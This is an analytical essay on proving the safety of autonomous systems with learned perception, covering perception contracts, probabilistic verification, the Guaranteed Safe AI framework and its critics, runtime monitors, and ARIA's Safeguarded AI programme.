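The method then calculates every state the aircraft could reach if perception gave any of the permitted outputs. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and builds a new contract. After 12 rounds, all the reachable states were inside the boxes. Li and colleagues did the same for a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

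| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that conformed, sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates that conformed, simulated flights in accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights in accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the method separates safe conditions from dangerous ones. In the aircraft's results, one rejected region surprisingly had nearly ideal ambient light, but glare at certain sun angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, the aircraft could land safely in much dimmer ambient light. For a different set of starting positions, the method found a combination of states and lighting in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

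The proof assumes that every estimate conforms, so it supports much less than the table might suggest. About 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 landings did not conform, or about 14 per landing. The contract doesn't limit the error in those estimates, so the theorem doesn't cover any landing that contains one. The aircraft probably recovered because the errors were small or brief. The direct evidence of safety is the 30 successful landings, which show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

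### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

A contract gives the permitted outputs for a known true state, but a car on the road knows only the output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For each output $z$, they find the set of true states in which the contract would permit it:

$$M^{-1}(z) = \{x : z \in M(x)\}.$$

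The car then acts as if it were in the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the software reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the car brakes as if the distance were 22 metres.

They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when it received the true positions. With learned perception, it left the lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 scenarios, all except those in clear weather. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73 per cent) safe. The car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than with the true positions, so the improvement did not come from driving much more slowly.

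Miao and colleagues learned the reverse map from about 5,000 pairs of states and outputs. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. In all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, they found outputs for which the set missed the true state, and they attribute the failures to those outputs. This is plausible, but they don't report how many such outputs occurred in the 33 successful runs, and at a rate of nearly 9 per cent there were probably some. The choice of controller also mattered. On the same roads and in the same weather, one controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none.

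Assuming the worst is safer for braking than for steering. Braking that is hard enough for a vehicle 22 metres ahead is also hard enough for one 33 metres ahead. But if the car could be near either edge of its lane, both possibilities are equally dangerous, and steering away from one edge takes the car towards the other. The safety proof assumes that an action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, which is false in this case.

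### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

Perfect conformance is unrealistic, so some researchers include the probability of errors in the proof. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a Caltech thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, starts from a detector's confusion matrix, which counts how often the detector gives each answer for each true class of object. In the chapter's example, a car must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise.

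The chapter includes results for PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on the public driving dataset nuScenes. For pedestrians, the counts give these percentages.

| Distance (m) | Labelled pedestrians | Classified as pedestrian | Classified as obstacle | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2,907 | 63.6% | 1.9% | 34.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 8,222 | 66.2% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| 21 to 30 | 6,887 | 62.3% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
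| 31 to 40 | 5,484 | 60.2% | 6.5% | 33.3% |

At each step, the controller receives one answer and chooses a speed. The percentages therefore determine the probability of each position and speed at the next step. This makes the system a Markov chain, meaning the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Standard software can then calculate the probability that the car stops in the right place.

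The result depends heavily on the controller. Suppose, as a simplification, that the car checks for a pedestrian once in each of the three nearest distance ranges. If one detection is enough to make it stop, the probability that it stops is 95 per cent. If it forgets earlier detections and stops in the right place only when all three checks succeed, the probability is 26 per cent. Badithela and colleagues do not model a car that remembers earlier detections, and they give this as one reason for their low results. But the 95 per cent figure assumes that the three checks fail independently. SMIRK's misses were far from independent, and a person hidden by a parked car at 25 metres may still be hidden at 15.

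Classifying more pedestrians correctly doesn't always make the system better. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily will also make the car stop more often at an empty crosswalk, which violates the requirement. Some errors don't matter. If five people are waiting together, the car stops even if the detector finds only one of them. Badithela and colleagues therefore also measure whether the detector correctly reports that an area contains a pedestrian. They divide the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car, so that detecting somebody behind the car can't make up for missing somebody in front.

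The same method can derive a detection rate from a requirement on the whole car, a step that SMIRK's safety case lacked. Let $P$ be the probability that the car behaves correctly when a pedestrian is present, $r$ the share of pedestrians that the detector classifies correctly, and $d$ the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. In one example, the car must achieve $P \ge 0.99\,(1 - 0.1d)$. By trying many error rates, the researchers found that their controller achieves at least $P = 1.58\,r - 0.622$ if $r$ is at least 0.6. Combining the two gives

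$$r \ge 1.02 - 0.063\,d.$$

At a distance of one unit, the detector must classify about 96 per cent of pedestrians correctly. The derivation is sound, but the target is only an illustration, since at 10 units it doesn't require the car to stop. According to the chapter, the calculated probabilities are also well below the 99.9999 per cent or more that such systems often need.

### Checking the model in a new environment

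Error rates from one dataset may not hold elsewhere. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this by using a range for each probability instead of a single number. They divide the possible states into tiles, collect perception errors in each tile, and use these data to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error. A verification program then finds the lowest chance of success that these intervals allow.

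Checking a new environment starts with collecting pairs of true and estimated states there. The next step is to calculate how likely it is, given these data, that the new error probabilities fall within the old intervals. The result is a level of confidence in a minimum success rate, such as 70 per cent confidence that the system succeeds at least 58 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it can estimate only roughly. The verified minimum chance of success was 58 per cent, although every test run in the original environment succeeded. For four new datasets from that environment, the confidence was between 65 and 78 per cent. Adding a constant bias to the estimates created ten different environments, in which the confidence was always zero and the agent succeeded between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time.

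This warning is right, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't establish whether these really differed from the original, yet a developer would most need help with those. The confidence they report is also the median over all tiles, so it could be zero in almost half of them. They chose the median because some tiles have too little data, but their formal guarantee depends on the tile with the lowest confidence.

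Their second experiment used camera images of a small car that has to climb a hill. They verified a 99.91 per cent chance of success from two starting states, but in one of them the car was already at top speed and about four steps from the goal. As with the cells in the taxiing proof, larger tiles make the result more pessimistic. In one comparison, halving the tile width raised the verified minimum chance of success from 4 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

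### What the true state has to contain

Perception contracts avoid the circularity argument for lane keeping because nobody has to define a lane in terms of pixels. Offset and heading are defined independently of the camera, and engineers can measure them with another instrument, such as an accurate GPS receiver. Testing conformance with the real camera would also remove the need for the coverage assumption, but the contract studies described above all used simulated images.

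Even with a real camera, conformance is an empirical claim about a stated range of environments. The landing study varied the light but not, for example, the condition of the runway markings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

Pedestrians are harder because the true state must already include whether one is present. The Caltech formulas contain "ped" as a value of the true state, and the counts they rely on come from human labels, so any disagreement between annotators affects those counts.

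In the braking example, a contract could allow the reported distance to be 12 metres too long, but it couldn't allow the software to miss a person entirely. For detection, the share of outputs that conform is therefore one minus the miss rate, and measuring it takes as many encounters as before. The contract still helps engineers decide how strict the requirement should be, because they can calculate from the car's speed and brakes the distance beyond which a miss doesn't matter.

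A contract can also resolve the contradiction about hidden people. It can allow the detector to report nothing when a person is completely hidden behind a parked van. The correctness condition then requires the controller to be safe without a report, so the car must slow down near parked vans. This replaces an impossible requirement on the detector with a feasible one on the controller.

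## Guaranteed safe AI and the sensors of its world model

Perception contracts let engineers prove that one controller is safe despite limited perception errors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework for proving the safety of AI systems in general, from self-driving cars to systems more intelligent than people. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI researchers, and Sanjit Seshia, who asked in earlier work how to specify a human detector.

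They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for such systems. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and their results hold only if conditions in use resemble those in the tests. ChatGPT's evaluators examined it for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

### World model, specification and verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier is a program that proves the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can produce this proof or bound.

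The formal definition shows where sensors come in. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ its possible observations. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A set can express uncertainty that nobody can quantify. For example, the model could allow every miss rate between 0 and 2 in 1,000 without treating any as more likely than the others.

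The AI chooses each action based on its past observations and actions, because it has no direct access to the true state. The definition therefore allows for imperfect sensors, which the ACAS Xu proofs left out. But someone has to work out what the sensors will report in each state.

### Where the proof needs to know about a person

Suppose a robot carries loads through an area that people sometimes enter, and the state includes a variable for whether a person is there. Each part of the framework then depends on sensor data.

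| Part of the framework | Question about the person | What Dalrymple and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Is anyone in the area now? | Infer it cautiously from observations |
| World model | What will the sensors report if someone enters? | Probabilities, partly learned from data |
| Specification | What counts as a person, or as harm to one? | A neural network for concepts that are hard to define, or a requirement on the whole system |
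| AI system | Should the robot stop? | Neural networks for perception |
| Runtime monitor | Do the readings fit the world model? | Switch to a backup system if they don't |
| Backup system | Where can the robot safely go or stop? | A smaller specification and weaker assumptions |

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the starting state in a footnote, where they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Elsewhere they mention programs that gradually refine a three-dimensional model of a scene, but they don't discuss how often such a program might miss a person.

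If a neural network is used to identify people, the proof applies to whatever the network classifies as a person, much as Kapoor and colleagues' monitor relies on reference photographs.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI are more ambitious about hardware. They suggest that designers could model sensors at the highest level of rigour in their scheme and build sensors that provably reveal tampering. Such sensors could ensure that an image really came from a robot's camera, but the robot would still have to work out whether the image showed a person.

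The paper's household robot example shows how easily a world model can leave out perception. The specification requires the robot to move safely around people, but the world model includes only home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, not the output of its cameras. The self-driving example is more complete, as it includes other road users, weather, models of the car's other components, and monitors that check the model's assumptions on the road. Both examples are short sketches, so the omission may not mean much.

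### How one missed person in a thousand changes the result

Suppose the verifier proves that the robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance per hour of harming someone, assuming its sensors always detect people. If ten people an hour come near the robot and the detector misses one encounter in 1,000, then on average one encounter every 100 hours goes undetected, and the proof doesn't cover it.

Most of these encounters may be harmless. If $h$ is the probability that an undetected encounter leads to harm, then

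$$\Pr(\text{harm in an hour}) \le 10^{-6} + 10 \times 10^{-3} \times h.$$

If one undetected encounter in 100 leads to harm, the last term is one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound the verifier proved. Reducing it to one in a million would require a miss rate of one in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, developers would need 300,000 encounters without a miss to show this, or more than three years of continuous work for one robot. If they don't know $h$ and have to assume that it is 1, they would need 30 million encounters, or about 340 years for one robot.

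Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors of this kind. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a proof over $n$ steps supports a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ that the system meets its specification in reality. If each encounter is a step, an eight-hour shift has 80 steps, and $0.999^{80}$ is about 0.92. The developers could therefore be only about 92 per cent confident of a safe shift, although the risk according to the proof alone is at most 8 in a million. The 92 per cent figure is pessimistic, because the formula counts every missed person as a violation.

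The developers could instead put the miss rate into the world model. The verifier would then calculate the whole risk and could show how a different design would reduce it. For example, a light, slow robot may be unable to injure anyone it bumps into, which makes $h$ very small. Engineers can establish this from the robot's mass and speed alone.

The miss rate still has to come from tests with known answers, and those tests assume that conditions in use resemble conditions in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize this assumption. An average can also hide a much higher risk for some people, as with SMIRK's construction worker.

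### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to physical systems. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by the software's internal design. They didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80 per cent that such a proof can't address.

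He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about initial conditions. Predicting how a new virus affects people might require a detailed model of a human body, and a project at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data from about a millionth of a brain. This objection is much weaker for the robot, which needs only one fact about the work area. But in the example, even a small error rate for that fact accounted for most of the risk.

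Dickson's main point is correct, but he says the framework's supporters mostly expect proofs that reduce the failure rate to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of harm, and by giving a formula for model error, they concede that the model may be wrong.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, and the important ones in perception can be easy to overlook.

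### An argument about self-driving cars

The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes a concrete application that builds on a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they wanted minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. The rules formalize what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. In the post's plan, a neural network may drive the car, but a simpler, verified program allows only actions that follow the rules. Engineers separately estimate how often the sensors fail.

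A commenter called Oliver objected that the rules describe a toy world. A car could follow them and still crash because the road was icier than its software estimated, or because it had misread the road's layout. The post's author had originally written that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong, but changed "have" to "cause" and added further assumptions.

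They also disagreed about pedestrians. Oliver first said, wrongly, that the rules didn't mention them, then that the paper treated them very briefly and assumed they followed rules too. The author replied with passages from the paper that require a car to be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian, and to brake for someone who entered the road at a safe distance, even if that person doesn't have priority.

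That last rule would have required Uber's car to brake for Herzberg, but it assumes her position is known. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, as the post says, but Uber's radar and lidar both detected her, so such an estimate wouldn't have included the errors that led to her death. The post mentions research on verifying learned perception but gives no failure rate for it.

Another commenter, Tom Dietterich, focused on this problem. He accepted that a perception system can measure its uncertainty about the kinds of input it was trained on. To do the same for unfamiliar things, it needs an internal representation that separates them from familiar ones, and he thought nobody can guarantee that it has one. He concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved. The author agreed with the general claim but didn't think it undermined the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause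 accidents.

Dietterich suggested the phrase "modulo assumptions", which the author added to the title, and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can shrink the assumptions. This is a useful standard for perception. It is a very large assumption that the sensors detect everyone. Engineers could instead make the much smaller assumption that the lidar registers any solid object more than a metre tall within 30 metres in dry weather, and they can test it without deciding what counts as a person.

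### Over-approximation and false stops

A third commenter doubted that the verified program could work. If the program allows only actions it can prove safe, the car may hardly be able to drive, and if it allows others, the proof fails. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, makes a similar objection to the whole framework. He thinks it unrealistic to expect world models that are both sound and informative enough to be useful.

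A model is a sound over-approximation if it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. A model in which anything can happen next is trivially sound, but no useful action is provably safe in it.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and that bound may be all the safety proof needs. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about initial conditions. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she argues, researchers don't have to simulate a body. They could check whether any of the virus's proteins can interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but those errors wouldn't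 let a dangerous virus through.

A comparable rule for the robot would be to treat every unexplained object as a person. Suppose that each hour it meets ten people and 200 unexplained objects, such as loose packaging and reflections, and stops for ten seconds each time. It would stand still for 35 minutes of each hour. Developers could reduce this by teaching it to recognize packaging, but then the rule would no longer cover a person the robot mistook for packaging.

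The rule also fails if the sensors don't register an object at all. A more cautious rule treats every part of the work area as occupied unless the sensors show that it is empty. Lidar can often show this, because a beam that returns from the far wall must have crossed empty space on the way. At 30 metres, beams separated by 0.2 degrees are about 10 centimetres apart, so an adult's torso can't fit between them. This argument relies on the physics of light instead of a definition of "person". It still has exceptions, such as a mirror that makes the space behind it look empty. The robot would also stop whenever dust or a very dark surface prevented a beam from returning.

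Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore seems too strong for a slow robot in a tidy warehouse, where a false stop wastes a few seconds. It is much more convincing for a car, which would have to slow down for every parked van and whose false stops are dangerous.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming observations with the world model's predictions. If they don't match, the system switches to a more conservative controller. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply disabling a self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state.

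Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This is true of an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantees here are conditional on the world model, so it makes sense to check whether the condition still holds. His remark does show that "guaranteed safe" can be a misleading name, and other commenters who support the work agree.

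A monitor works well if the prediction is a simple range. When the model predicts at most 50 degrees and the thermometer shows 55, something is clearly wrong. For a camera, the monitor needs its own description of which images to expect from an empty work area and which from an occupied one. Without it, a dark image of a missed worker may fall within the range the model predicts for an empty area at night. The monitor then reports no problem, although the model's state is wrong. Checking the detector's output doesn't help either, because the detector reports "no person", which matches the model's prediction for an empty area. The objection that an input model only relocates the gap therefore applies to the monitor too.

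A monitor with a different sensor would catch some of these errors. If the camera system reports an empty area but a heat sensor detects something at body temperature, the robot can stop. The improvement depends on how often both sensors miss the same person.

Ammann also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which makes the proof easier. An advanced controller drives the system while a simpler baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. It checks that the system will stay in states from which the baseline controller could still bring it to safety. If it wouldn't, the baseline controller takes over.

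This works well when the AI's plans are the main source of danger. It also shortens the period each proof has to cover, so the world model has less time to go wrong. But whether a state is recoverable depends on what is in it. If the state estimate omits a worker behind the robot, the check may approve a plan to reverse, and the baseline controller may reverse too.

*Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles because it can't have all three properties it needs. The paper proposes a different architecture and evaluates it on lidar-based obstacle detection and camera-based lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar.

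### Well-understood domains

Ammann considers the framework best suited to domains with solid scientific knowledge and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She doesn't claim that it solves every problem in AI safety, and thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless a model can reliably simplify those actions.

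This restriction removes much of the perception problem. A voltage reading or a stock count has a defined meaning, like the inputs of ACAS Xu. A model can simplify pedestrians' movement by assuming a maximum walking speed, but this is useful only once the system has detected a pedestrian.

Developers can sometimes turn an open domain into a well-understood one. A factory can put a fence around a robot and a light beam across the entrance, and stop the robot whenever anything breaks the beam. "Someone may have entered" then has an exact meaning, and a false alarm only causes an unnecessary stop. If nobody is inside when the robot starts and the fence leaves no other way in, the safety proof no longer depends on image recognition. But household robots and cars on public roads can't work behind a fence.

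Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters point to closed domains when they argue that the framework is feasible, but to the dangers of powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together make a large difference, for example by protecting critical infrastructure from attack. This is plausible for software, but it doesn't extend the guarantees to machines that have to recognize people.

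### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann later took over as director. The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, specialized machine learning, and applications. The applications were meant to show AI controlling or managing real physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

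ARIA cancelled most of the machine-learning part of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the most advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would soon exist anyway, and that the programme would probably have selected no team for the next phase. ARIA instead expanded the work on tools and widened its scope beyond controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification.

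ARIA later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. First-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. ARIA again cites the pace of AI progress as its reason, which it says disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

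The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirms the change. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann also says that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Neither she nor ARIA gives perception as a reason, and the change isn't evidence that the framework failed on physical systems.

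It does affect what the programme is likely to show. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls traffic between computers. Its inputs are digital messages in defined formats, so a success would be good evidence for AI-assisted verification but wouldn't test any claim about cameras or people. Ammann still plans to move into physical systems as the tools mature, and her list of possible applications includes robots in human environments. The work on tools still includes runtime monitoring. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
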